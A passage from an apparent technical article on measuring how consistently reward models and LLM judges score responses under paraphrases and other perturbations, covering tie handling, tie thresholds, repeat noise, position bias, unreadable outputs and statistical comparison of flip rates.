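*Ties Matter* shows how much this can distort a comparison. Rounding the scores of Metric-X, a leading translation metric, into a small number of equal-width bins raised its average tau-b substantially. Responses of similar quality fell into the same bin, so the hardest groups became entirely tied and dropped out of the average. The same problem affected a real ranking on the English–German data. MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X, 0.281 against 0.270, but its average covered 773 source segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296.

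The paper recommends pairwise accuracy with credit for ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the same strict order + pairs tied in both) / (all pairs)

This value is always defined, so no group drops out. For a reward model's scores before and after a perturbation, it equals 100% minus the flip rate that counts any changed verdict. Model B's value is 70%.

The formula counts a correct tie and a correct ranking equally, so it may not show when a model is good at only one of them. *Ties Matter* therefore also calculates precision and recall for ties. In a perturbation test, precision is the share of ties after the perturbation that were also ties before it, and recall is the share of original ties that remain. For model B, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

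### A model that gives every response the same score

Consider a reward model that gives every response a 7, whatever the prompt. It's useless for choosing a response. It is also useless as the only reward in GRPO, because every score equals the group average and training has nothing to reinforce. But several metrics show it as perfectly consistent:

| Metric | Result for a constant score |
|---|---|
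| Flip rate, under any of the three rules | 0% |
| Accuracy drop, with ties wrong or half credit | 0 points |
| Accuracy drop, with ties excluded | Undefined |
| Margin shrinkage | 0 |
| Score variance | 0 |
| Pairs with the same verdict | 100% |
| Exact-order consistency, if tied responses share a rank | 100% |
| Tau-a | 0 |
| Tau-b | Undefined |
| Stable nonzero ordering share | 0% |
| Tie rate | 100% |

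The tie rate and the stable nonzero ordering share show the problem directly. Accuracy with half credit for ties is less informative, because this model scores 50%, the same as a guessing model does on average.

When labels include ties, a model that always gives the same verdict can have fairly high accuracy. On the English–German translation data, the experts' scores were tied for 53.4% of pairs, so a metric that always declared a tie would be 53.4% accurate. The best real metric reached 60.5%. A reader who compared these figures with 33%, the accuracy of guessing at random among three verdicts, would greatly overestimate both metrics.

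Few reward models give constant scores, but a coarser scale brings any model closer to doing so. Merging the grades 6, 7 and 8 would remove every flip among responses in that range, and the model's scores would no longer separate those responses. A low flip rate is therefore weaker evidence of consistency when a model has many ties than when it has few.

### Tie thresholds for scalar scores

Scalar reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, even when the responses are equally good. When two scores are close, a tiny change in either can reverse their order and count as a flip. A researcher can introduce ties by treating any score difference below a threshold as zero.

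*Ties Matter* describes tie calibration, which chooses the threshold by trying the observed score differences and keeping the one that gives the highest pairwise accuracy against human scores. This makes it fairer to compare metrics that rarely tie with metrics that often do. On the English–German data, the best threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X and 15 for a judge based on GPT-3.5, since the two use very different scales.

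Tie calibration needs human labels that include ties. If every pair has a chosen and a rejected response, declaring a tie can never match the label, so the best threshold is zero. Choosing the threshold that maximizes agreement between the scores before and after a perturbation is not a substitute for these labels, because any threshold larger than every margin would turn all pairs into ties and give 100% agreement, as a constant model does.

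Model A, the invented scalar model, shows how quickly this happens:

| Threshold | Tied before | Tied after | Full reversals | Any changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A tie threshold of 0.5 removes every full reversal from a model that changes its preference in 40% of pairs. Whether that is fair depends on how the scores are used. If the developer treats responses within 0.5 of each other as interchangeable, those reversals may not matter. If software picks whichever response scores higher, each reversal still changes which response it picks.

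A threshold also makes the flip rate depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying all of model A's scores by 10 changes none of its preferences, but its smallest margin becomes 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 then creates no ties, and the rate of full reversals returns to 40%. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the model's median margin on the original pairs solves this, because the threshold then scales with the margins. The same threshold should apply after the perturbation, so that shrinking margins produce extra ties.

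Even with fixed units, the best tie threshold for one metric did not carry over from the 2021 data to the 2022 data in a second language pair, Chinese to English. *Ties Matter* suggests this was because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Thresholds also don't produce a consistent ranking, so exact-order consistency has no single order to compare. For example, if a difference of 1 counts as a tie, scores of 1 and 2 are tied and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not.

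If a dataset includes several equally good responses to a prompt, a researcher can avoid setting a threshold for ties by comparing the spread of their scores with their lead over a bad response. Suppose three correct answers score 4.2, 4.0 and 3.9 and a wrong one scores 2.0. The correct answers span 0.3 points, and the lowest is 1.9 points above the wrong one. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 4.5, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, the order stays the same, so there are no flips. But the correct answers now span 1.9 points, and the lowest is only 0.6 points above the wrong one, so the ratio of span to lead has risen from 0.16 to 3.2. Adding a constant to all four scores or multiplying them by a positive number would not change this ratio.

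## Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model supports all five metrics and gives nearly the same score each time it is run on the same text. A generative reward model may support only some of them, depending on its output, and its verdict may change even when the input doesn't. Reports of its flip rate should therefore also include how often the verdict flips on identical inputs.

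The same language model can judge responses in several formats. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares pointwise, pairwise and three-way judging by language models that supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Win rates on hard prompts rose with the number of judgments, while results in other categories mostly stopped improving at pairwise judging. A developer may change formats to improve training, and a consistency figure measured in the old format may not hold in the new one.

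### Metrics available for each output type

| Output | Flip rate and accuracy drop | Margin shrinkage | Score variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pointwise grade | Yes, with a rule for ties | Yes, in grades | Yes | Yes, with a rule for ties |
| Probability of "YES" for one response | Yes | Yes, in log-probability | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise verdict | Yes | No | No | Only after combining verdicts |
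| Probability of "A" for two responses | Yes | Yes, in log-odds | Only against a fixed reference response | Only after combining comparisons |
| Listwise order | Yes | Only as a gap in rank | Only as variance of ranks | Yes |

A pairwise verdict compares two responses without scoring either one, so researchers cannot calculate the variance of a response's score. The verdict also does not show how strong the preference is, because the model writes the same letter for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one.

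Developers can compute scores from verdicts. In one method that Wang and colleagues test, the model compares the responses in a group two at a time, and each response's score depends on how many comparisons it wins. Developers can then calculate variance and rank correlation, but each score depends on the other responses in the group. If a paraphrase reverses one verdict, one response gains a win and the other loses one. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each of the three responses wins once and they tie.

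The second method compares each response with the same small set of reference responses and counts how many of them the response beats. This score doesn't depend on the other candidates, so it is better suited to measuring variance, provided the reference responses stay the same before and after the perturbation.

Rank correlation can be computed directly from a listwise order, but converting the order to 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, as Zhou and Li do, adds no information about margins. First place always leads second by one point, however close the responses are. The points also always add up to 10, so they would not change if a perturbation lowered the model's assessment of all four responses equally.

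### Margins from token probabilities

If a pairwise model gives the token "A" a probability of 90% and "B" 10%, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. This can serve as a margin, since the Bradley-Terry formula converts 2.2 back to 90%. A scalar model learns its margins from annotators' choices, but a language model assigns "A" a probability even without training on preferences. In that case, the 90% is the model's probability of writing "A", which may differ from how often annotators would prefer response A.

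The units differ further when the model judges one response at a time. Zhou and Li call their YES-or-NO setup a verifier and use the log-probability of YES as the score. If the probability of YES is 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one, the margin is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. With log-odds as the score, the margin is 1.79. Both scores put the responses in the same order, so they give identical flip rates and rank correlations but different values for margin shrinkage.

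Log-probabilities also compress differences between responses that the model rates highly. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009 in log-probability, while 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 2.3. In log-odds, both gaps are 2.3. A perturbation could therefore appear to shrink margins more for poor responses than for good ones because of the log-probability scale.

Another method in Zhou and Li's comparison, EndoRM, adds up the log-probabilities of the response's own tokens and gives each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before. The first 50 tokens carry 97% of the total weight. RMGAP's chat responses average 775 tokens, so an edit near the end of a typical response would barely change its score. A test that edited only the endings would make EndoRM look very consistent.

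Zang and colleagues define a reward model's confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the difference between two rewards. They also describe generative models that use a label's probability as the reward. The difference between two such rewards can't exceed 1, so these models' confidence must lie between 27% and 73%. Completely reversing a preference would lower it by at most 46 points, while the confidence of a scalar model with large margins could fall by almost 100.

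Zang and colleagues also calculate an effect size, which partly addresses this by dividing the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the falls. The division cancels out compression that shrinks every fall by the same factor, but not compression that affects some pairs more than others.

Written reasoning can distort the margin much more. Wang and colleagues report that token probabilities "often collapse" when a model reasons before its verdict. They probably move towards 0 or 1, because once the model has written that response A is better, "A" is almost certain to follow. The token's probability then measures how well the verdict matches the reasoning, but doesn't account for the chance that the model would have reasoned differently.

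Suppose a model argues for A in 80% of its runs and, after any argument, writes the matching letter with a probability of 0.99. Its overall probability of choosing A is 0.79, a margin of 1.35 in log-odds. But each run shows a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, a margin of 4.6 or −4.6. If a paraphrase lowers the share of arguments for A from 80% to 60%, the true margin falls from 1.35 to 0.40. Comparing one run before the paraphrase with one run after it would show either no change or a change of 9.2. Averaging the token probability of A over many runs and then converting the average to log-odds recovers the true margin.

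Wang and colleagues' training results give indirect evidence of how much the collapse matters. They trained a language model with generative reward models of two sizes and tested it on five benchmarks, with and without reasoning by the language model, for 20 results in total. Removing the reward model's reasoning, which should make its probabilities collapse less, improved 14 of the 20 results and raised the average over all 20 by 0.5 points. Keeping the reasoning but replacing the probabilities with win counts improved all 20 results, by 3.3 points on average. Win counts also use more comparisons per response, so this larger gain can't all come from avoiding collapsed probabilities.

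### Repeat noise in sampled verdicts

A researcher can measure repeat noise in a pairwise verdict as the share of repeated runs on the identical input that disagree. If a model favours one response with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree when the first favours that response and the second doesn't, or the reverse:

P(disagree) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9, this is 18%, so a test with one run before a paraphrase and one after would report that flip rate even if the paraphrase had no effect. The rate is 2% at *p* = 0.99 and peaks at 50% when *p* = 0.5.

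The usual correction subtracts repeat noise from the flip rate, but this can be misleading when the perturbation changes how noisy the verdict is. If the perturbation changes *p* to *p*′, the flip rate is *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*). The table starts from *p* = 0.9 and compares two corrections.

| *p*′ after perturbation | Flip rate | Minus repeat noise before | Minus average of noise before and after |
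|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14% | −4 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 8 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32 points | 16 points |
| 0.1 | 82% | 64 points | 64 points |

Subtracting only the noise rate on the original inputs gives a negative result when the perturbation makes the model more decisive. It also counts added noise as an effect of the perturbation, which is reasonable if the researcher wants to measure any loss of reliability. Subtracting the average of the two noise rates leaves (*p* − *p*′)², which is zero only if the probability of the verdict stays the same, but this requires repeated runs on both the original and perturbed inputs.

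A developer can reduce repeat noise by taking a majority vote over several runs. At *p* = 0.9, two majority verdicts disagree 5.4% of the time if each uses three runs, and 1.7% if each uses five. Wang and colleagues use eight votes per comparison because verdicts can vary, especially when the model reasons first. Voting helps less with close pairs. At *p* = 0.6, using three votes lowers the disagreement only from 48% to 46%.

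### Repeat noise in scalar models

A scalar model does not sample its output, so in principle the same input always gets the same score, but the software that runs the model can change the result. A user of the RewardBench evaluation software obtained accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% for one reward model on the same data when processing one, two and three inputs at a time.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that the software's maintainers found several causes of variation in scores. One type of model handled batches incorrectly, so five identical copies of an input in one batch received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. A model without this fault gave all five copies −1.11. Truncation, which shortens inputs that are too long, could remove the final token, where a scalar model computes its score. Using the wrong chat template, the text that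 marks where each speaker's turn begins, also caused variation.

The maintainers then turned off truncation and changed where the software pads short inputs. In tests on 985 pairs, the accuracy of the model in the user's report ranged from 46.5% to 47.9% across five batch sizes with the wrong template, and from 45.2% to 46.1% across four batch sizes with the correct one. According to Interconnects, an unavoidable error of 1% to 3% is likely in most accuracy results. The models tested are early open ones, so newer models and software may vary less.

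Interconnects also proposes that models with larger margins should be less sensitive to this noise. The published figures don't show this pattern. Three models with average margins of 2.6, 0.8 and −0.16 had accuracies that varied by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 points across batch sizes. But accuracy is a weak test because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

A researcher should keep the batch size and template the same before and after a perturbation, although this doesn't remove every difference. Adding quotation marks or a web address makes an input longer, which can change its padding or push its final token past the truncation limit. Scoring the unchanged inputs again at a different batch size shows how much the software alone can change the scores.

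### Response order in a pairwise prompt

Many language models favour either the first or the second response they are shown. If a researcher shuffles the responses separately for the original prompt and the paraphrase, some flips will come from the change in position. Each pair therefore needs the same order under both wordings. The chosen response should come first in half the pairs, since otherwise a preference for one position would raise or lower accuracy.

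Fixing the response order prevents these false flips but can hide real ones. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a response are the model's real preference plus 3 if that response comes first, or minus 3 if it comes second. A paraphrase changes the real preference from 0.5 to −0.5. With the response first, the log-odds fall from 3.5 to 2.5, so the model still chooses it. With the response second, they fall from −2.5 to −3.5, so the model still rejects it.

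Running both orders and averaging the log-odds gives 0.5 before the paraphrase and −0.5 after it, which reveals the flip. Averaging the probabilities also finds the right winner, but it shrinks the margin. Before the paraphrase, the probabilities are 97.1% and 7.6%, which average to 52.3%, or log-odds of 0.09 instead of 0.5. A stronger position preference would shrink the margin further, so researchers who want to report margin shrinkage should average log-odds.

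If the model gives only verdicts, its verdicts in the two orders either pick the same winner or contradict each other. Treating a contradiction as a tie is a natural choice, but the flip rate then needs a rule for ties. Running both orders also doubles the number of judgments, and any repeats to measure noise add more.

### Flip rates of safety judges

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured both repeat noise and the effect of rewording. Each of their judges reads a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, rather than comparing responses. The rewordings change active sentences in the policy to passive ones, substitute synonyms, or move exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each reworded policy kept the original meaning.

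The judges ran at temperature 0, and each judged the unchanged input three times. The table shows the repeat noise, the excess flip rate above that noise, and the raw flip rate, calculated by adding the two.

| Judge | Repeat noise | Excess flip rate | Implied raw flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
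| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 5.5% |

Weng and colleagues report raw flip rates of 7% to 9% for GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the type of rewording. Most of these flips also occur when nothing changes, and the remaining excess of 1.1% is not statistically significant. Gemini-3-Flash has a similar raw rate, but most of its flips appear only after rewording.

The 1.1% is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because it combines opposite results from two datasets. The excess was significant on ASSEBench, at 3.2%, and negative on R-Judge, at −2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.0% to −0.7%). The negative excess means that on R-Judge the judge flipped less often after rewording than between identical runs.

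The correction itself could produce such a result. Weng and colleagues define each record's reference verdict as the majority of the three unchanged runs. If they count flips against this majority, the flip rate includes less noise than the disagreement rate between two single runs. For a verdict that occurs 90% of the time, a new run disagrees with the majority of three earlier runs 12.2% of the time, while two single runs disagree 18% of the time. Subtracting 18% from 12.2% would give an excess of −5.8 points for a rewording with no effect.

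This bias can be at most half the repeat noise, or 3.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, so that model's excess could be as high as 4.5%. The size of the bias depends on how the noise is spread across records. If every record gets its usual verdict 96.5% of the time, the noise would be 6.8% and the bias would be close to its maximum. The noise would also be 6.8% if 13.6% of records were equally likely to get either verdict and the rest never changed, but the bias would then be zero.

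Repeat noise also needs to be measured in the same period as the perturbation test. When Weng and colleagues collected new data later, Gemini-3-Flash's repeat noise had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. They note that providers may have updated the models in the meantime. Subtracting the earlier noise rate from the new flip rate would have attributed several percentage points of ordinary variation to the rewording.

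### Unparseable outputs

A generative model's output sometimes contains no verdict that the software can read. Gemini-3-Flash judged 300 records, but unreadable output on the unchanged prompts left 55 of them without a usable measure of repeat noise. The other 245 records, each with three reworded policies, gave 735 comparisons, and the output after rewording was unreadable in 153 of them (21%).

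Weng and colleagues report an excess flip rate of 7.6% when they leave out the 153 failures and 26.6% when they count each one as a flip. Leaving them out assumes that the missing verdicts would have flipped about as often as the others. The higher rate is a worst case. In that calculation, a failure on an unchanged prompt removes the record, while a failure on a reworded prompt counts as a flip, even though some of the 153 might have occurred without any rewording.

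Reporting the share of unreadable outputs before and after the perturbation would separate unreadable outputs from changed verdicts. A rise in that share would show that rewording makes the model less usable, even if its readable verdicts never change. The report also needs to state the output format and how it was enforced, since Weng and colleagues asked for structured output in the prompt but did not use providers' tools to enforce it.

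Replacing unreadable grades with a default value, such as the 5 that Zhou and Li use, can make failures look like stability. If a model's grade for a response is unreadable under all three phrasings, the response receives three identical grades and the model appears perfectly consistent on it. Counting failures as flips would instead make the model appear inconsistent.

### RMGAP's results

RMGAP's 24 configurations range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the table gives results for seven of them. Best-of-four accuracy is how often the model ranks the response that suits the prompt above the other three. Exact-order consistency requires the same ranking under all three phrasings.

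| Model and output | Exact-order consistency | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 57.95% | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 42.26% | 52.51% | 29.15% |
| Qwen3-235B, pointwise | 40.01% | 58.08% | 34.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | 34.58% | 66.81% | 43.82% |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 16.34% | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 10.08% | 67.83% | 46.75% |
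| Qwen2.5-7B, listwise | 1.64% | 58.23% | 36.84% |

The Skywork model and the listwise Qwen3-235B are almost equally accurate, but their consistency differs by 42 points. Zhou and Li attribute the low listwise consistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in a single pass. The number of orders can't be the whole explanation, because every model in the benchmark ranks the same four responses. The listwise models differ from the others in that they write the whole ranking at once.

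Changing the output format has a large effect even within one language model. Qwen3-235B is 24 points less consistent when it ranks four responses together than when it grades them separately, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is 32 points less consistent. Both are more accurate, by 12 and 15 points respectively, when they rank the responses together.

Ties may account for part of this trade-off. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so every tie is an error. This penalises whole-number grades but not listwise orders. Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy with pointwise grades is 30%. If it orders at least half of untied pairs correctly, at least 40% of all its pairs must be tied.

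The effect of ties on consistency is less certain, because the formula doesn't specify how to rank tied responses. If the software lists them in a fixed order, a model that gives all four responses the same grade under every phrasing counts as fully consistent. But a one-point change in a grade can create or break a tie and make the group fail. Ties can't explain the gap between the Skywork model and the listwise Qwen3-235B, since listwise orders have no ties and scalar scores almost never do.

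The all-or-nothing metric widens that gap. If each of the six pairs in a group keeps its order independently, the Skywork model's consistency of 57.95% means that 91% of its pairs keep the same order under all three phrasings, and the listwise Qwen3-235B's 16.34% means that 74% do. When a pair's order changes, two of the three comparisons between phrasings show a flip, so the average flip rates are about 6% for Skywork and 17% for Qwen3-235B. This is still a threefold difference, so the metric probably doesn't create the gap.

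Without the independence assumption, the share of pairs that keep their order could be from 58% to 93% for the Skywork model and from 16% to 86% for the listwise one. These ranges overlap, so confirming the size of the difference would require the individual rankings.

Sampling could explain much of the listwise result. Zhou and Li describe the scoring procedure without giving a temperature or results from repeated identical prompts. If a listwise model put each pair in its usual order 90% of the time, independently of the other pairs, three runs on the same prompt would all agree on a pair 73% of the time and on the whole ranking 15% of the time. That is close to the 16.34% measured for Qwen3-235B across paraphrases, so a model with no sensitivity to wording could produce a similar figure.

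The order of the responses in the prompt is another possible cause. Zhou and Li shuffle the four responses before a listwise model sees them, to reduce the effect of position. They don't specify whether the three phrasings of a prompt share the same shuffled order. If the order differs between phrasings, the metric combines the effects of position and wording.

The verifier's result is easier to interpret because its score is a real-valued log-probability, calculated without sampling a verdict. Its consistency of 34.58% is 23 percentage points below the Skywork model's, and neither ties nor sampling is likely to explain the gap. But the verifier is a general assistant that follows a judging prompt, while the Skywork model learned from a large set of preferences, so the comparison can't show whether the scalar output or the preference training makes the Skywork model more consistent.

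The benchmark's two implicit models also produce real-valued scores, and their exact-order consistencies of 56% and 59% are similar to the Skywork model's. Their pairwise accuracies are only 54% and 55%, so they keep nearly the same rankings across paraphrases but choose the suitable response only slightly more often than chance.

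## When figures for two reward models can be compared

If one reward model has a flip rate of 12% and another has 15%, the gap may come from differences between the tests rather than the models. It may also be due to chance, or some flips may be correct because the edits changed which answer was better. These problems remain even when both tests use the same tie rule and score scale.

### The same pairs

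Suppose a reward model flips 2% of easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, and 20% of close pairs. Its flip rate is 5.6% on a test set with 80% easy pairs and 11% on a set with 50%. Researchers who tested two such models, one on each set, could mistake the 5.4-point gap for a difference between the models. Similarly, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* that including many easy pairs in an accuracy test makes a reward model look better than it is.

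When two reward models have to be tested on different sets, researchers can at least match the sets' shares of easy pairs. They should measure difficulty independently of both models, for example by the gap between human ratings rather than by either model's margins. Matched sets may still differ in subject, length or labelling errors, so using the same pairs for both models is safer.

Flip rates for two reward models may not be comparable even when they come from the same dataset, because some flip rates count only the pairs a model ranked correctly before the perturbation. Those pairs probably include a larger share of easy ones for a model with 60% accuracy than for one with 90% accuracy. A fair comparison uses either all pairs or only those that both models initially ranked correctly.

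### The same perturbed texts

Two tests that both use "paraphrases" can differ in severity, because the word covers anything from replacing two words to rewriting the whole prompt. A language model asked twice for a paraphrase may make a small edit once and a complete rewrite the other time. Random typing errors also vary, since an important word may be misspelled in one run but not in another. The reward model tested on milder edits will look more consistent. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the perturbed texts as well as the code that produced them.

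The choice of editor can also favor one model. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested three language models and used one of them to write the more complex edits. They acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

The risk is greater with adversarial edits. If a researcher searches for edits that fool one reward model and then tests them on another, the second will usually look more consistent because nobody searched for its weaknesses. The fair approach is to run the same search against each model, with the same number of attempts, even though the resulting texts will differ.

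### The same averaging over perturbation types

Two invented reward models, C and D, show how the choice of average can reverse a comparison:

| Perturbation | Pairs | Model C's accuracy drop | Model D's accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 2,000 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Swapped answer formats | 100 | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average over all pairs | | 3.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Average over the two types | | 16 points | 7 points |

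Model C has the smaller drop when every pair counts equally, but model D has the smaller drop when every perturbation type counts equally. C's average over pairs therefore can't be compared with D's average over types. Wu and colleagues warn that their accuracies can't be compared directly with published RewardBench results, because RewardBench uses a more complex average. If a report gives the drop and the number of pairs for each perturbation type, readers can calculate whichever average they need.

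### Similar starting accuracy

A reward model that starts near 50% has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a perturbation reverses a share *q* of a model's preferences, whether or not they were correct. If the initial accuracy is *a*, the negative flip rate is *aq* and the positive flip rate is (1 − *a*)*q*, so:

accuracy drop = *aq* − (1 − *a*)*q* = *q*(2*a* − 1)

If two models each change 10% of their preferences (*q* = 10%), accuracy drops by 9 points for a model that starts at 95% and by 2 points for one that starts at 60%. Dividing each drop by how far the initial accuracy was above chance (*a* − 50%) gives 20% for both models, which correctly shows that they are equally unstable.

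With this adjustment, Wu and colleagues' standard reward model shows a much larger loss on Chat Hard than on Chat, even though its accuracy fell by nearly the same amount on both. It started at 93.6% on Chat and lost about 35% of its lead over chance. On Chat Hard, it started at 70.6% and lost about 80% of its lead, ending 4 points above chance.

The adjustment is approximate because real flips are more common among close pairs. It is also unreliable for models whose initial accuracy is near 50%, because a small error in that accuracy greatly changes the result. Reporting the flip rate avoids the division.

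### Sampling error on 500 pairs

A flip rate measured on a sample of pairs would be slightly different on another sample. If *n* pairs are independent and a share *p* of them flips, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose model C has a flip rate of 12% on 500 pairs, and model D has a flip rate of 15% on a separate sample of 500. The standard errors are 1.45 and 1.60 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.16 points. The 3-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance.

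That result doesn't show that the models are equally consistent. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so model D could be considerably less consistent than model C. If the true rates were 12% and 15%, a study would need about 2,000 separate pairs per model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

Testing both models on the same pairs can make the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and basing the standard error on those differences. For flips, only the pairs on which one model flips and the other doesn't affect the gap. If *u* pairs flip only for model C and *v* only for model D, the standard error has the same form as for an accuracy drop:

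standard error = √(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)² / *n*) / *n*

On 500 shared pairs, model C flips 60 and model D flips 75. The table shows how the result depends on the overlap.

| Both flip | Only C flips | Only D flips | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51 | 66 | 2.16 points | 1.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 1.73 points | 1.7 |
| 45 | 15 | 30 | 1.33 points | 2.2 |
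| 60 | 0 | 15 | 0.76 points | 3.9 |

An overlap of 9 pairs is expected by chance, and the paired test has no advantage over an unpaired one in that case. With an overlap of 45 pairs, the same two flip rates differ significantly. A reader can't calculate the overlap from the two rates, so a paper should publish either the result for each pair or the paired standard error.

Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a judge chooses response A 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under another. At temperature 0, it should always choose A under the first wording and B under the second, so a difference of two percentage points becomes a complete reversal. The test should use the temperature the developer will use in practice.

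### Several perturbations of one prompt

Five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts produce 500 results, but they are not 500 independent results. If the two responses to a prompt are close in quality, several of its paraphrases may flip the preference. At a flip rate of 12%, the formula for independent pairs gives a standard error of 1.45 points. If flips under different paraphrases of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the correct standard error is:

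1.45 × √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) = 2.7 points

The 500 results are then about as informative as 147 independent ones. Testing 500 prompts with one paraphrase each would give a more precise estimate from the same number of judgments.

Kaplan (2026) faces the same problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether retraining changes a language model's behavior. Most of the test questions have six paraphrases, so Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions.

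To estimate the standard error of the gap between two reward models' flip rates, a researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all five paraphrases and both models' results for each drawn prompt. The researcher calculates the gap in flip rates and repeats the draw several thousand times. The standard deviation of those gaps is the estimate. Drawing single paraphrases instead would treat related results as independent and make the estimate too small. If a prompt has several response pairs, they should stay together too.

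Standard errors can be much too small if they ignore that some questions are related. Miller found that standard errors that account for this were 1.1 times as large on one reading test, 1.9 times as large on a set of translated mathematics problems and 3.05 times as large on another reading test. Resampling prompts doesn't account for the choice of perturbation types, so a precise result for typing errors and paraphrases may not apply to translation.

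### More than two reward models

Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and ran a standard test on each of the six pairs. At least one difference appeared significant in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

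In real results from six language models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences looked significant, but only three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pairing the questions didn't change the uncorrected count of five, so it can't replace the correction. RMGAP's 24 configurations allow 276 pairwise comparisons, and about 14 would be expected to look significant at the 5% level even if all 24 configurations were equally consistent.

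### When a flip is justified

More pairs don't help if the edits are invalid. For example, if an edit removes "two" from the ocean prompt, the correct order of the responses can change, but a test that requires the same order would count that change as a failure.

Suppose models C and D judge another 200 pairs, and annotators find that the edit reversed the correct preference in 20 of them:

| Flips | Model C | Model D |
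|---|---|---|
| All 200 pairs | 30 (15%) | 22 (11%) |
| 180 pairs with the same correct answer | 14 (7.8%) | 18 (10%) |
| 20 pairs with a reversed correct answer | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |

Model D looks more consistent over all 200 pairs, but model C has the lower flip rate on the valid ones. C's overall rate is higher because its preference usually changed when the edit reversed the correct answer. Invalid edits therefore inflate the flip rate most for the models that follow the prompt most closely.

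Annotators should check a random sample of all the perturbed pairs, without seeing the models' verdicts. If they checked only the flips, they would find C's 16 justified changes but miss the 16 pairs on which D should have changed its preference and didn't.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) divides validity into three conditions. The kind of edit and its expected effect must fit what the judge is supposed to measure, the edited text must contain the intended change, and the expected effect must apply to that particular text. The same edit can have opposite expected effects on different scores. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision, but if the detail was missing, it should raise a score for coverage.

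SANE uses a language model to design tests for each scoring criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao compared it with the Judge Reliability Harness (JRH), an open-source tool with a fixed list of edits. They made each decision by majority vote over three GPT-5.2 verdicts.

| Condition | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Test fits the scoring criterion | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Text makes the intended change, if the test fits | 70.8% | 86.0% |
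| Expected effect applies, if both other conditions hold | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three conditions hold | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About four in ten potential test cases failed with either tool, and nearly all of the failures involved the first two rows. No human checked these decisions, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Checking whether a test fits the criterion is probably harder for a general reward model than for the judges in this study, because the judges have written definitions of qualities such as fluency and toxicity. A reward model trained on preferences may have no written rule for whether formatting should matter.

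The choice of valid tests can also change which judge looks best. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 language models by how often they passed valid tests of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source. The Spearman correlation between these rankings and the models' performance on human-labeled examples was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for JRH.

JRH gave most judges similarly high pass rates, so small errors could change their ranking. It also had only 55 valid cases, compared with 165 for SANE. At a pass rate of 90%, 55 independent cases give a standard error of 4 percentage points. The low correlation may therefore reflect tests that were too few, too easy or unsuitable. Correlations across only 11 models are also imprecise.

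### False alarms in language tests

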